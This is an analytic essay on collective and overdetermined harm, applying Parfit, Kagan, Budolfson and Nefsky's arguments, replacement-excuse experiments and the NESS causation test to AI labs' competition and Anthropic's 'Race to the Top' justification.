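Parfit uses voting as an example of a small chance that can matter. If a vote has a one-in-100-million chance of deciding an election that affects 200 million people, its expected benefit is twice the average benefit per person, which may well outweigh the trouble of voting. Nuclear engineers would be wrong to ignore a one-in-a-million daily chance that a component causes a catastrophe, because there are many components and many days. Over a million independent chances of this size, the probability of at least one catastrophe is about 63%. The same reasoning applies to a widely used AI model. If each conversation carried a one-in-a-billion chance of serious harm and the model held 100 million conversations a day, serious harm would occur once every ten days on average.

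Parfit adapted Glover's example of the bandits to address small effects. At first, a thousand torturers each have one victim, and each turns a switch on the victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but by the end of the day the victim is in severe pain. The torturers then change the system so that each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as before, but none of these Harmless Torturers makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse.

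Parfit himself argues that they act wrongly because pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice. Each torturer adds a tiny amount to the pain of a thousand people, and these amounts add up to as much as the severe pain that each torturer used to inflict on one person. Labs with many users are in a similar position. If one lab's products made each of 100 million people spend a minute a week sorting through machine-written junk, nobody would much mind the lost minute, but together they would lose about 1.7 million hours a week.

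### What a group does together

Some people deny that a pain can be worse if nobody can notice the difference. On their view, no Harmless Torturer hurts anyone, so Parfit offered them another explanation of why each torturer acts wrongly, based on what the torturers do together. If people will suffer when enough members of a group act in a certain way, and each member knows this and believes that enough others will do it, then each acts wrongly by joining in.

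Parfit applied the same idea to overdetermination. Two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither gunman changes whether the man dies, but together they kill him. Parfit thought that each gunman acts wrongly because his act belongs to a set of acts that together do harm.

But any act can be grouped with countless others. The man would also have lived if the two gunmen and a dancer in another city had all acted differently, yet the dancer plainly did not kill him. Parfit therefore chose the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which in this case is the two gunmen.

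This works less well for the five data centres that overloaded a grid with room for three. Any two of the labs could have prevented the overload by not building, but there are ten possible pairs and the definition doesn't select one. We could say that every lab in at least one such pair is involved, which gives the sensible answer that all five are. But it is still unclear what a lab should have done if it knew that the other four would build regardless.

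Asking what would happen if everybody did the same is also not enough to show that a small contribution is wrong. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, points out that if a whole city walked down one quiet street at once, people would be crushed. This gives nobody a reason to avoid the street on a day when there is no such crowd.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, worries more generally that even if a group has a duty, it isn't obvious that the duty passes to each member, or what a member should do if it conflicts with their own. Eggleston (2009), in *Does Participation Matter?*, argues that Parfit was inconsistent because he gives a rescuer whom a fifth person could replace no credit for taking part, but holds that each gunman does wrong by taking part in a killing that would have happened anyway.

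Four years later, in the unfinished draft *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) withdrew the appeal to sets of acts, writing that "the mistake was mine". He now thought people could act wrongly together even if each acts rightly, given what the others do. But only individuals can make decisions or deserve blame, so the practical question is what each should do on the evidence available. Parfit's answer was that each should choose the act with the greatest expected goodness, meaning the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability.

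The right act may be one that is certain not to have the best outcome. Suppose that ten miners are together in one of two shafts, each equally likely. Closing the first floodgate saves all ten if they are in the first shaft and none if they are in the second. Closing the second floodgate does the reverse. Closing a third saves nine wherever they are. Closing the third is the right choice, although somebody who knew where the miners were could have saved all ten.

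Part of the earlier view is still useful. In 1984 Parfit wrote that people should ask whether they belong to a group that could do better, and whether they could persuade its other members. The head of a lab could realistically do this, since there are only a few rivals to approach. Parfit's advice amounts to a duty to seek cooperation, whether or not the lab would do any good by stopping alone.

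### Kagan's thresholds

If expected effects are to do all the work, somebody has to show that a single small act has a large enough expected effect. Kagan's argument concerns a shopper buying a factory-farmed chicken. The butcher doesn't order a new bird each time one is sold, but orders a crate of 25 whenever 25 have gone. Most purchases therefore seem to change nothing. Let T be the number of purchases that triggers a new order, and h the harm to one chicken. Then:

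1. The chance that a given purchase triggers an order is 1/T.
2. An order brings T more chickens into the farm, so the harm it triggers is T × h.
3. The expected harm of one purchase is (1/T) × (T × h) = h.

The crate size, T, cancels out of the expected harm, so the shopper doesn't need to know whether the butcher orders chickens in crates of 25 or 144. A larger crate makes it less likely that a purchase triggers another order, but proportionally increases the harm if it does. If one chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating it, the shopper should not buy the chicken.

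Kagan then corrects a simplification by pointing out that a purchase makes a difference only if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25. If exactly 25 people buy chickens that day, all of them make the difference, not just the 25th customer, because the order would not have gone out had any one of them stayed away. If 67 people buy chickens, nobody's purchase makes a difference, because 66 purchases would also have led to two orders. A shopper who knows nothing about the total should assume a 1 in 25 chance that it is an exact multiple of 25, and the answer is again h.

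In the Harmless Torturers case, no single turn of a switch appears to trigger anything. Kagan replies that it is impossible for the turns together to cause pain if none of them makes a difference. A victim asked whether they are in pain would say no with every switch off and yes with all thousand on. The answer has to change somewhere in between, even if only from a confident no to a hesitant one, so at least one switch makes a difference to how the victim feels, and each torturer may be the one who turns it.

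Asker (2023) reports in *The problem of collective impact* that Julia Nefsky rejects this argument and thinks some harms may build up gradually without sharp boundaries. *Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy* goes further and suggests that there may be no fact of the matter about whether one more contribution played any part in such a harm. Howard Nye thinks expected-value reasoning can be extended to these cases. The dispute matters much more for diffuse effects of AI, such as a slow decline in people's trust in what they read, than for a failed power grid or a successful attack, where the harm occurs at a recognisable point.

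Kagan's argument is easier to accept when there are only a few contributors. Suppose ten labs sell similar AI trading agents, and markets will crash once some unknown number of labs have done so. If every number from one to ten is equally likely, a lab that joins the other nine has a one-in-ten chance of triggering the crash. With three labs, the chance would be one in three. A lab would need very large benefits to outweigh even a one-in-ten chance of a market crash, whereas the pleasure of one Sunday drive might outweigh its expected harm.

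### Budolfson's buffers

Mark Budolfson objects that Kagan's first step is usually false. The chance of triggering an effect is 1/T only for someone who has no idea how far away the threshold is, and people often know a good deal about that.

In Budolfson's example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of each month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000. A neighbour burns the rest in a stove. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next time, so crossing that threshold would add 5,000 shirts. For one purchase to cause one extra shirt on average, it would need a 1-in-5,000 chance of being the sale that crosses the threshold. But sales have never come near 18,000, so the real chance is far lower, and the expected effect of buying a shirt is close to zero.

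Budolfson thinks real supply chains also have buffers. Shops and wholesalers throw away some meat or sell it for dog food, and this slack absorbs small changes in demand. Even small buffers can absorb these changes if they are reliable. American ranchers also tend to raise as many cattle as their land and money allow, so a one-cent price change would hardly affect herd size.

One reply is that sellers adjust their buffers. If a grocer always stocks 10% more than last week's sales, one fewer sale reduces the next order by 1.1 chickens on average, so the buffer slightly increases the shopper's effect. Richard's case is different because he prints 20,000 shirts regardless of sales. Brian Hedden, whose reply Asker describes, says that Budolfson's argument requires detailed knowledge that shoppers rarely have, such as where the thresholds are and how many other people will buy.

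In *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell asks how many people would have to change their behaviour to get through the buffer. If every group that might realistically cooperate is too small, those groups have no more reason to act than the individual does, so the individual is not failing to do something that would be worthwhile for a group.

In the grid example, the chance that one contributor is decisive depends on how many contributors there are and what is known about them. The grid again has 3 gigawatts to spare, and each of five labs may build a 1-gigawatt data centre. If each of the other four has an independent 70% chance of building, the probability that exactly three of them build, making the fifth lab's decision decisive, is 4 × 0.7³ × 0.3, or about 41%. If the labs are replaced with 5,000 small firms that may each draw 1 megawatt, the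 greatest possible demand is the same, but a firm is decisive only if exactly 3,000 of the other 4,999 build. The table gives the chance of being decisive in each case, first if the 70% figure is known and then if the true figure is equally likely to be anything from 50% to 90%.

| Who may build | Chance of being decisive if the others' rate is known to be 70% | Chance if the rate is anywhere from 50% to 90% |
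|---|---|---|
| Five labs, 1 gigawatt each | 41% | 37% |
| 5,000 firms, 1 megawatt each | Practically zero | 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000 |

Budolfson is right when the firms know the rate. About 3,500 of them will build, and the number will rarely differ from that by more than a hundred, so a single firm has almost no chance of being decisive at the threshold of 3,000. When the firms don't know the rate, each has a 1-in-2,000 chance of being decisive, which is more than its 1-in-5,000 share of the greatest possible demand. The disagreement between Budolfson and Hedden is therefore largely about what shoppers know. This hardly matters for the five labs, because each lab's chance of being decisive is large either way.

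A lab can still lose that chance of being decisive if its rivals' plans are certain. If the other four data centres are already running, the grid will fail with or without a fifth. A lab may sometimes be in this position, but it would have to be very sure of its rivals' plans. If each of the other four has a 95% chance of going ahead, the remaining lab still has a 17% chance of being decisive. If the plans are certain but nobody has started building, Chappell's question has an encouraging answer, because only two labs need to hold back to prevent the failure.

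### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky thinks both sides concede too much by assuming that an act can matter only if it might make a difference. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, argues that an act can help bring about an outcome without making a difference to it, and that this is a reason to do the act or to avoid it. But not every causal contribution helps. Asker gives the example of people who bail water out of a leaking ship with buckets, although infallible pumps will start in time to save it. If they bail fast enough, their work is part of what keeps the ship afloat, but it is superfluous because the ship was never going to sink.

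According to Nefsky, an act is not superfluous if, at the time, the outcome might fail to occur partly because too few people act this way and might occur partly because enough people do. No single act has to decide the outcome. In the grid example, a lab that commits to building a data centre while its rivals are still undecided could help to overload the grid, even if five data centres are eventually built and four would have been enough.

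This fits the common view that the five labs together overloaded the grid. It also makes timing very important. If criminals can already download five equally dangerous models and nobody can withdraw them, a sixth release may be superfluous on Nefsky's test, at least for attacks that need only one model. This excuse is unavailable to the early labs but available to a lab that waited until the danger was unavoidable before adding to it. That seems too generous if the lab had a chance to prevent the danger.

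The main difficulty is how strong these reasons are. Nefsky says their strength depends on how serious the outcome is, how much the act could causally contribute to it and how open it still is. Asker argues that the reasons can then become very weak. A person who gives up meat contributes only slightly to ending factory farming, and new laws or cheaper substitutes may well do more. If a small chance of making a difference is too weak a reason, so is a small chance of helping. Nye (2024) argues that accounts based on helping also need to adjust the strength of reasons to the expected benefits, which would bring them much closer to Kagan's.

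In *What Is the Point of Helping?*, Fanciullo doubts that helping gives us reasons to act. The argument adapts a case in which ten thousand people in a desert are desperately thirsty, and you can add your pint to a water cart that will be shared equally among them. In Nefsky's version, 9,999 other people might also add a pint. Fanciullo replaces them with one machine that will release either 9,999 pints or none. Adding your pint now seems pointless, since nobody will notice it either way, but whether the thirst will be relieved is just as uncertain as before and still depends on how much water goes into the cart.

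Nefsky could answer that only people's acts count, and the machine doesn't act. Fanciullo then imagines 9,999 separate machines, each as likely to add a pint as the person it replaces. It would be odd if your reason to contribute disappeared because machines had replaced people. Nefsky's account may need a better explanation of which contributions belong together. Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, offers an alternative in which an act matters by making the outcome more or less secure, even when it doesn't change the outcome.

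Asker's objection is weak when applied to a frontier lab, because the possible harm is serious, the outcome is often still open, and one lab's contribution is large compared with a shopper's. A lab therefore has a substantial reason for restraint on either Kagan's account or Nefsky's, unless it has good evidence that the harm will happen in full without it.

### Engineers, suppliers and users

The inefficacy objection is harder to answer for people who contribute through a lab. Suppose that every time twenty engineers leave a dangerous project, its release slips by twenty weeks. Kagan's formula gives each resignation an expected delay of one week. But the lab may keep spare staff, and an engineer can know this far better than a shopper can know a wholesaler's stock. Hedden's appeal to ignorance is therefore less convincing here. If the engineer knows that five idle colleagues could take over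 the work tomorrow, Budolfson's objection applies almost exactly.

It doesn't apply to every engineer. Someone who alone understands a safeguard, or whose signature the lab needs before a release, may be as decisive within the company as the lab is within the industry. Suppliers vary in the same way. A firm that sells standard cooling fans knows that the lab could buy them elsewhere, while the only maker of an essential chip could hold up several labs at once. (Whether it excuses anyone that somebody else would do the job is a separate argument.)

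For an ordinary user, the numbers are closest to those in the chicken case. If a company builds one more data centre for every million new subscribers, each new subscriber has an expected effect of one millionth of a data centre. Spare capacity might reduce this effect, though the company might also add spare capacity as subscriptions grow. Budolfson notes that relying on buffers has an awkward consequence, because producers could deliberately create more waste so that no single purchase had any effect. Each purchase would then seem harmless because the producer had behaved worse.

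Katz argues that a purchase contributes causally to a company's wrongdoing even when so many other people buy that the purchase makes no difference. That may be enough to involve the customer in the wrong, but it doesn't show that the contribution is large. A millionth of a data centre's harm could easily be less than the good someone gets from a year's use of an AI model, and if so, Kagan's argument gives them no reason to cancel their subscription.

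## The argument that someone else would build it anyway

A lab with a large share of the total risk can't claim that its contribution is too small to matter, but it may still say that another company would have made the same contribution. This is the replacement argument, the claim that an act is permissible because someone else would otherwise do the same or worse. In numbered steps:

1. If this lab does not build the system, another developer will.
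2. The harm will then be at least as great as if this lab had built it.
3. An act is wrong because of a harm only if the harm would have been smaller without it.
4. So the harm does not make it wrong for this lab to build the system.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Parfit's case of the two gunmen is a reason to doubt step 3, since both seem to act wrongly even though neither changes whether the man dies. Most of the debate about AI, however, concerns steps 1 and 2.

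### Same harm, worse actor or good influence

In the no-difference version of the argument, the outcome is the same whoever acts. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) quotes Andrew Fastow, Enron's finance chief, who helped the energy company conceal its losses. Fastow said that if he had refused, Enron would have found somebody else, but that this didn't excuse him any more than it would excuse a murderer.

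In the worse-actor version, the replacement would do more harm. Falk and colleagues give the example of Boris Johnson, who as a British minister in 2016 resisted a call to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia. He told Parliament that other Western countries would happily take over the trade with fewer scruples. The good-influence version is more ambitious, because a lab that uses it claims its presence makes other labs safer.

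One inequality covers all three versions. Suppose a lab would add D percentage points of risk through its own models. If it stayed out, there is a chance q that a replacement would appear and add R points. The lab's influence also lowers its rivals' combined risk by I points, or raises it if I is negative. If we treat small risks as simply adding up, the lab makes the world safer only if

D < q × R + I

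The no-difference version assumes that q is 1, R equals D and I is zero, so the two sides are equal. In the worse-actor version R is larger than D, and in the good-influence version I is positive. If a lab would add 2 points, its replacement would add 3, and the lab's influence is zero, then the chance of replacement has to be above two-thirds.

Competitors often replace only part of what a company would have supplied. When a supplier leaves a market, prices tend to rise and customers buy somewhat less. Courts have had to consider this effect when mining companies argued that other mines would supply the same coal. A company can also enlarge its market. *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2024) mentions an American drug distributor that denied having any influence on how many opioids doctors prescribed. In the same market, Purdue Pharma's marketing of the opioid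 OxyContin increased both sales and overdose deaths. A replacement may also arrive late. If a rival would have built the same AI system a year later, the lab that built it first took away a year others could have used to prepare.

A lab that relies on the no-difference version also gives up most of its claim to credit for the benefits of its work. If another company would have caused the same harm, another company would presumably have discovered the same medicines. The lab can't easily combine this version with the good-influence version either, because its existence can't both make no difference and make the industry safer.

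### George and the weapons laboratory

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known example of the worse-actor version in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. He has poor health and small children, and the family depends on his wife's work, which strains them all. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. When George says he opposes such weapons, the colleague answers that the research will continue without him, and that the post would otherwise go to a chemist without such scruples who would pursue the work with more zeal.

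A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, would say George should take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would be developed more slowly. Williams thought utilitarians would have to regard this answer as obviously right, whereas many people would wonder whether it could be right at all.

Williams objected that utilitarianism makes George as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does. George must then take the other chemist's zeal into account, and it can oblige him to spend his working life on something he deeply opposes. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity, by which he meant the connection between what people do and the commitments they build their lives around. He thought people can't be expected to drop those commitments whenever somebody else's plans change the calculation.

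One reply is that George's integrity does not help the people whom the weapons might kill. Williams did not think that integrity outweighs every consequence, but he gave no rule for when it does. Someone whose deepest commitment is to curing diseases with AI could also appeal to integrity as a reason to keep building it. Williams's objection is therefore a better argument that George may refuse the job than that he would be wrong to accept it.

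George's case is also a poor match for founding a new AI company. He would fill an existing post and so keep the zealous chemist out. Someone who founds a lab usually keeps nobody out, because the existing labs carry on with one more competitor. The comparison works better for an engineer, or for a chief executive whose board has a more reckless candidate ready.

George, the reluctant chemist, would also do good only by working slowly, which he might manage for years in a government laboratory. An AI lab that worked slowly would lose customers, staff and investors to its rivals, and so lose the position it was meant to keep from them. To keep it, the lab may have to work almost as zealously as the company it fears.

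### Doing harm and choosing the lesser evil

Williams's objection relies on a distinction between doing harm and failing to prevent it. Most people think it is worse to push a stranger into a river than to fail to pull one out. If George accepts the job, he helps to make weapons, and if he refuses, he fails to stop someone else from making them. Similarly, a lab that builds a model imposes the risk itself, while a lab that declines only allows the lab that replaces it to impose one.

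The inequality can include this distinction if we multiply D by how much worse it is to do harm than to allow it. Suppose a lab would add 2 points of risk, but if it stayed out, a replacement would appear with 90% probability and add 3 points, for an expected increase of 2.7. Without this weight, the lab should go ahead. If doing harm counts one and a half times as much as allowing it, the lab's 2 points count as 3 and it should stay out. Nobody has a principled way to choose the weight, and consequentialists would say it should be one, since victims have no reason to care whose model harmed them.

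The distinction matters much less when the same people are in danger either way. If everyone's risk of dying in a catastrophe falls from 2.7% to 2%, the lab hasn't sacrificed anyone for somebody else's benefit. The distinction would matter more if the lab moved the danger from one group to another, for instance by testing its systems in a country that had no say in the decision.

A lab can also admit that it does harm and claim that it is choosing the lesser evil. The criminal law has a similar defence of necessity, which might protect someone who burns a neighbour's field to keep a fire from reaching a town. Writers and legal systems differ on the details, but the defence generally depends on conditions like these:

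- The greater harm is likely if the agent refuses to act, and the agent has good evidence for this.
- The act would prevent or reduce that harm.
- No less harmful way of doing so is available.
- The harm avoided is clearly greater than the harm done.
- The agent was not at fault for creating the emergency.

The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code of 1962 contains a limited form of the condition about fault. A person who recklessly created the emergency cannot use the defence against a charge that requires only recklessness.

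A lab will find the condition about alternatives difficult to meet. People who fear careless developers can research safeguards, evaluate other companies' models or campaign for regulation without adding another competitor. A lab might answer that some safety research requires the most capable models, or that governments listen more to companies with successful products. Both answers are plausible, but the lab still needs evidence of how much more good it does this way than it could have done in other ways.

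The condition about fault becomes harder to meet as a lab succeeds. A newcomer can say that the race began before it arrived, but after several years among the leaders, it is one of the reasons its rivals are hurrying. Hannah Arendt, writing in 1964 about people who had served the Nazi regime, warned that those who choose the lesser evil quickly forget that they chose an evil. Even if the defence was good when a company was founded, it may not be good now, so the company has to check whether it still applies.

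### Anthropic's founding theory

Anthropic's leaders justify the company's existence mainly by the good-influence version of the argument. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of disaster depends on how people build AI and is not fixed like the odds of a dice throw. Anthropic's founders believed that a careful company could reduce the risk across the industry below what it would be without that company.

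Amodei calls the mechanism a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes technical safety methods that other companies can adopt. Its responsible practices attract talented people, so competitors copy those practices to recruit. Its published risk analyses help the public oversee the industry. Amodei stresses that the phrase does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

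When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of some practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so. He thinks that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and that people underestimate these pressures because they are decentralised.

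Amodei concedes that there is "a real tension here", because a leading company has more power to push others to do better but also accelerates the field by being ahead. He thinks Anthropic has made many mistakes but that its record over six years supports the strategy, and he says it has at times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. He considers halting AI development infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

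That promise doesn't quite match the theory. Suppose it is possible to build AI safely, but Anthropic's success makes its rivals hurry more than its example makes them careful. Anthropic would then be raising the total risk, and the founding theory would be false, but Amodei's condition for stopping would not be met. A condition that matched the theory would require Anthropic to stop, or at least give up its place at the front, if it were raising the total risk on balance.

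The net effect is hard to make favourable because the same success that helps a lab reduce its rivals' risk also makes them hurry. In the earlier five-lab example, a lab had to cut its rivals' risk by about a quarter. A lab that also makes them hurry has to do them even more good than that.

The Race to the Top probably also works better for some practices than for others. A company that wants to attract recruits can publish a safety policy or start an interpretability team (a group that studies what happens inside models) at modest cost. Delaying a profitable model for three months is much more expensive, and a rival that doesn't delay gains customers. Competition could therefore spread the cheap practices widely while leaving the expensive ones, which may matter most, to companies willing to lose money on them. Amodei's recruitment story doesn't settle this, because a company can be interested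 in a practice without adopting it.

A reputation for safety can also attract people who make AI more capable. In *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) describes Jacob Coxon, who left OpenAI for Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. Coxon specialised in the stage of training in which new models learn from vast amounts of data. In September 2026 he resigned from Anthropic, writing that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that improves itself. Anthropic gained from his move from OpenAI and OpenAI lost, so the effect on the speed of the whole field is unclear, and the move wasn't obviously a gain for safety.

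Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment science, said publicly that Coxon was right about the danger, but he stayed at the company. Like George and his older colleague, he and Coxon can agree that the work is dangerous and disagree about whether to do it. The size of the risk doesn't easily settle their disagreement. If anything, a larger risk makes it both more important for careful people to be involved and more objectionable to help build the technology.

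Amodei also makes a worse-actor argument about states, writing that authoritarian governments must not be allowed to build powerful AI first. Kampmark (2026), in *Counterfeit righteousness*, a hostile commentary on Amodei's earlier essay, objects that a small elite has controlled AI development in democracies as well as in authoritarian countries. This is true but not decisive, since elites in democracies still have to deal with courts and elections. A more serious problem is that the argument supports a lead for democracies, not for Anthropic in particular. If Anthropic left the field, OpenAI and Google would still be there. Anyone who thinks labs are easy to replace should also think a democratic lead can survive the loss of one, unless the lead is very narrow.

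### What would confirm or refute the theory

The best evidence for Anthropic's theory would be rivals copying its safeguards, especially costly ones. The evidence would be stronger if rivals adopted a practice soon after Anthropic did, if their internal documents gave Anthropic or its recruits as the reason, and if they kept the practice when it began to cost them sales. An investigator would have to rule out other causes, such as a new law or an accident that caused widespread alarm. One way is to compare practices that Anthropic introduced with similar practices that it did not introduce. If both spread equally fast, Anthropic's example probably had little effect.

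The theory would look worse if rivals' records showed that they had shortened tests because of an Anthropic release, or if investors had put more money into competing labs because of Anthropic's revenue. Evidence that rivals ignore Anthropic altogether would also count against it, because the company would then have no influence on them while its own models still added some risk.

Delays also provide evidence. If Anthropic holds back a model and its rivals use the time for more testing, Anthropic can slow the field. If the rivals release on schedule, it probably can't, at least not alone. Amodei could make the theory easier to test by naming practices and predicting which rivals will adopt them and by when. Most of the evidence he currently offers comes from his own experience at Anthropic, the company whose existence the theory justifies.

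### Experiments on the excuse

Amodei may be right about Anthropic, but people also have a selfish reason to believe that others would take their place. Economists have tested how readily people use this excuse when money is at stake.

In the main experiment by Falk and colleagues, published in *The Review of Economic Studies* in 2020, 252 people in Bonn, mostly students, chose whether to take €10 and have a healthy young mouse gassed. The experimenters showed them a video of how the mice would die. 124 participants decided alone about one mouse each, and 128 decided in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. The members of a group chose at the same time. Anyone who chose to kill received €10, whatever the others did, but a single such choice was enough to kill all eight mice.

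Among people who decided alone, 46.0% took the money, compared with 58.6% of those in groups, and every mouse in every group died. If deciding in a group had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

Most of the extra deaths came from the rule that one person's choice was enough, not from the change in behaviour. Even if group members had refused the money as often as people who decided alone, all eight would have refused in only 0.54⁸, or 0.7%, of groups. The same can happen with AI if one careless lab is enough to cause a disaster. Some safety measures work the other way, because a single lab can publish a fix that everybody uses. *When are groups less moral than individuals?* (Campos-Mercade, 2022) examines situations in which one person's costly choice is enough to produce a good outcome. In these situations, a group is more likely than a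 single person to produce the good outcome if most people are immoral, but less likely if most are moral.

In the mouse experiment, the less people expected all seven others to refuse the money, the more often they took it themselves. Half of them put the chance that all the others would refuse at 10% or lower, but at the actual rate of refusal it was about 0.2%. About 18% of those who were certain that they could not save the mice still refused the money.

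(The experimenters used surplus mice, which laboratories would otherwise have gassed. They revealed this only afterwards, so the people who took the money had a genuine replacement argument and did not know it.)

In an earlier version of the paper, Falk and Szech (2017) report similar results from a second experiment, in which 481 people chose between €10 for themselves and a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. Some decided alone, and others decided in groups of eight, where one member taking the €10 cancelled all eight donations. The share who took the €10 was 39.7% among people who decided alone, 58.3% in groups that decided simultaneously, and 72.1% in groups whose members chose in turn, knowing the earlier choices. Once someone in these last groups had taken the money, almost everyone who chose later took it too. When the groups repeated the task, the share who took the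 €10 rose by 12 to 14 percentage points, while it hardly changed among people deciding alone.

These experiments test whether people behave worse when others may cause the harm anyway. They don't quite test replacement, in which a competitor takes an opportunity because somebody else passed it up. Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, tested replacement in a series of experiments and found that a clear social norm may limit the effect of the excuse that someone else would do it. Their 2017 working paper stated the finding more strongly, reporting that people did not use the excuse at all where a norm condemned the selfish act. People were more inclined to act selfishly if another person could do so instead only when no norm existed.

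Ziegler and colleagues found that norms gave much less protection. They set up markets with five buyers and five sellers, in which each trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 for measles vaccines. In one market, each trader could trade only one unit, so a refusal could prevent a trade. In another, any trader could serve the entire market, so someone else could always step in. Only 16% of participants in the one-unit market attempted trades that earned very little compared with the donation they cancelled, compared with 83% in the market where others could replace them. Participants in the two markets considered trading inappropriate to about the same degree.

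This design also avoids a flaw in earlier research on markets and morals. *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, by Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, reproduced the main effect of an older mouse-trading experiment, but showed that people had behaved worse because they made the decision repeatedly, not because they were in a market. Ziegler and colleagues therefore had a comparison group make individual decisions as many times as the traders traded.

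Merely mentioning the excuse has a smaller effect. *Excuse My Behavior* (Danzer and Holzmann, 2025) asked 2,369 people in Germany to choose between a cheap flight from Munich to Paris and a more expensive but cleaner train journey, with a chance that the choice would have real consequences. Some read that if they didn't take the flight, someone else might. In these preliminary results, they chose the flight 5.5 percentage points more often than people who had read no excuse. There was weaker evidence of a similar effect for cotton shirts and no evidence of one for apples.

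The market results suggest that even a safety norm every lab sincerely endorses may not restrain any of them if each thinks the others will act regardless. But none of these experiments involved AI, and students with €10 at stake may behave differently from executives with billions at stake.

Onlookers may accept the excuse up to a point. In three experiments in *If not me, then who?* (Wu and Gerstenberg, 2024), people judged a contributor to be less responsible the easier it would have been to find a replacement. For example, a carpenter who helped to build a ship got less credit if the village had several other carpenters. These were good outcomes, and blame may work differently. In *Responsibility Attribution Under Institutional Variation* (Kraus, 2026), 270 people played a game in which three members of each group voted in turn on whether to divide money unfairly, and the losers could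 pay to punish them. The losers mainly punished the first person to vote for the unfair division, whereas an earlier study had found that they punished the decisive voter most. If people judge labs in the same way, the lab that starts a race may be blamed more than the one whose entry makes it dangerous.

### When every lab uses the argument

All the labs can use the replacement argument, and they may all be telling the truth. If any four of five labs would fill the gap left by the fifth, the no-difference version is true of all five. The labs cannot all be safer than their rivals, but each might be safer than the newcomer that would replace it.

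The argument that a lab makes the others safer through its influence can be true of every lab at once. Suppose that five labs share their safety methods and each runs an independent 1% risk of disaster. If any one lab disappeared, the other four would lose its methods and their risk would rise to 1.5% each. With five labs, the total risk is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. With four, it is 1 − 0.985⁴, or 5.9%. Each lab can therefore truthfully say that its existence makes the world safer, even though there would be no such risk without the labs.

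The argument can still be sound advice to a single lab. In this example, the fifth lab reduces the risk by staying if the other four will continue regardless. But even if each lab is justified in staying, it doesn't follow that the five are justified in what they do together. Each lab's justification takes the conduct of the other four as given, and when we judge all five at once, no lab's conduct can be taken as given.

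People who accept the argument can also help to make it true. Falk and colleagues describe moral unravelling in their groups. When some people would take the money anyway, anyone else's refusal is less likely to save the mice. Some of the others then take the money too, which gives still more people the same excuse. Similarly, a lab's chief executive who says that the company has no choice because its rivals won't stop gives those rivals another reason to think the same.

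The heads of labs can talk to each other before choosing, unlike the students in Bonn. A lab that says its rivals would carry on without it can ask them whether they would stop if it did. It can also support an agreement under which they would, as Amodei's proposals for a slower common pace partly do. If it never asks, or lobbies against such an agreement, it helps create the situation it uses as an excuse.

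## Assigning causation and blame when no contribution was decisive

Suppose the labs carry on and the harm they feared occurs. Someone then has to decide which labs caused it and how much each is to blame. The usual test is whether the harm would have happened "but for" what a lab did. This test fails when the harm is overdetermined, as it was when the five data centres overloaded a grid.

Suppose five labs each decide whether to deploy a model with weak safeguards. Criminals use every deployed model to find new ways of attacking hospital computers, and the hospitals can cope with attacks from two of these models but not from three. If all five labs deploy, the attacks would still have succeeded if any one lab had held back, so under the "but for" test no lab caused the harm.

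By the but-for test, an act causes an outcome only if the outcome would not have happened without it. The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), give the example of a candidate who wins an election by 11 votes to 0. Changing any one vote would not have affected the result, so by this test none of the eleven votes caused the victory, whereas in a 6–5 win all six winning votes would have. The test also fails when there is a backup. Suppose Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle, but Billy's rock was just behind and would have shattered it anyway. The test then implies that Suzy didn't break the bottle, which is an odd conclusion.

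### The NESS test

The legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré described a better test, which Richard Wright later developed. It is called NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". As Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, sets it out, an act caused an outcome if there is a set of events such that:

- all the events in the set actually happened, and the act is one of them
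- together they were sufficient for the outcome
- without the act, the rest of the set would not have been sufficient

In the hospital example, any three of the five labs' deployments were enough to cause the harm, but two were not. Each deployment is therefore a cause, because it belongs to a set of three that would not have been enough without it.

Porter and colleagues suggest using the NESS test for harms from AI. On their view, a lab must be a cause of a harm to be morally responsible for it, but it need not be the only cause or the most important one. Passing the test therefore removes the defence that the lab had no part in the harm, but it doesn't show that the lab did anything wrong.

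The test's main weakness is that nobody has properly defined "sufficient". In an example that Halpern takes from Wright, Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison takes effect. Drinking poisoned tea seems sufficient for death, so Claire's poisoning would be a cause too. Wright replies that a sufficient set of conditions must also include Pamela being alive when the poison takes effect. Halpern objects that the tea was already sufficient, since anyone who drinks it will die of the poison or of something quicker. If we add that condition, it's unclear why we shouldn't also add that Pamela had no immunity and that nobody gave her an antidote.

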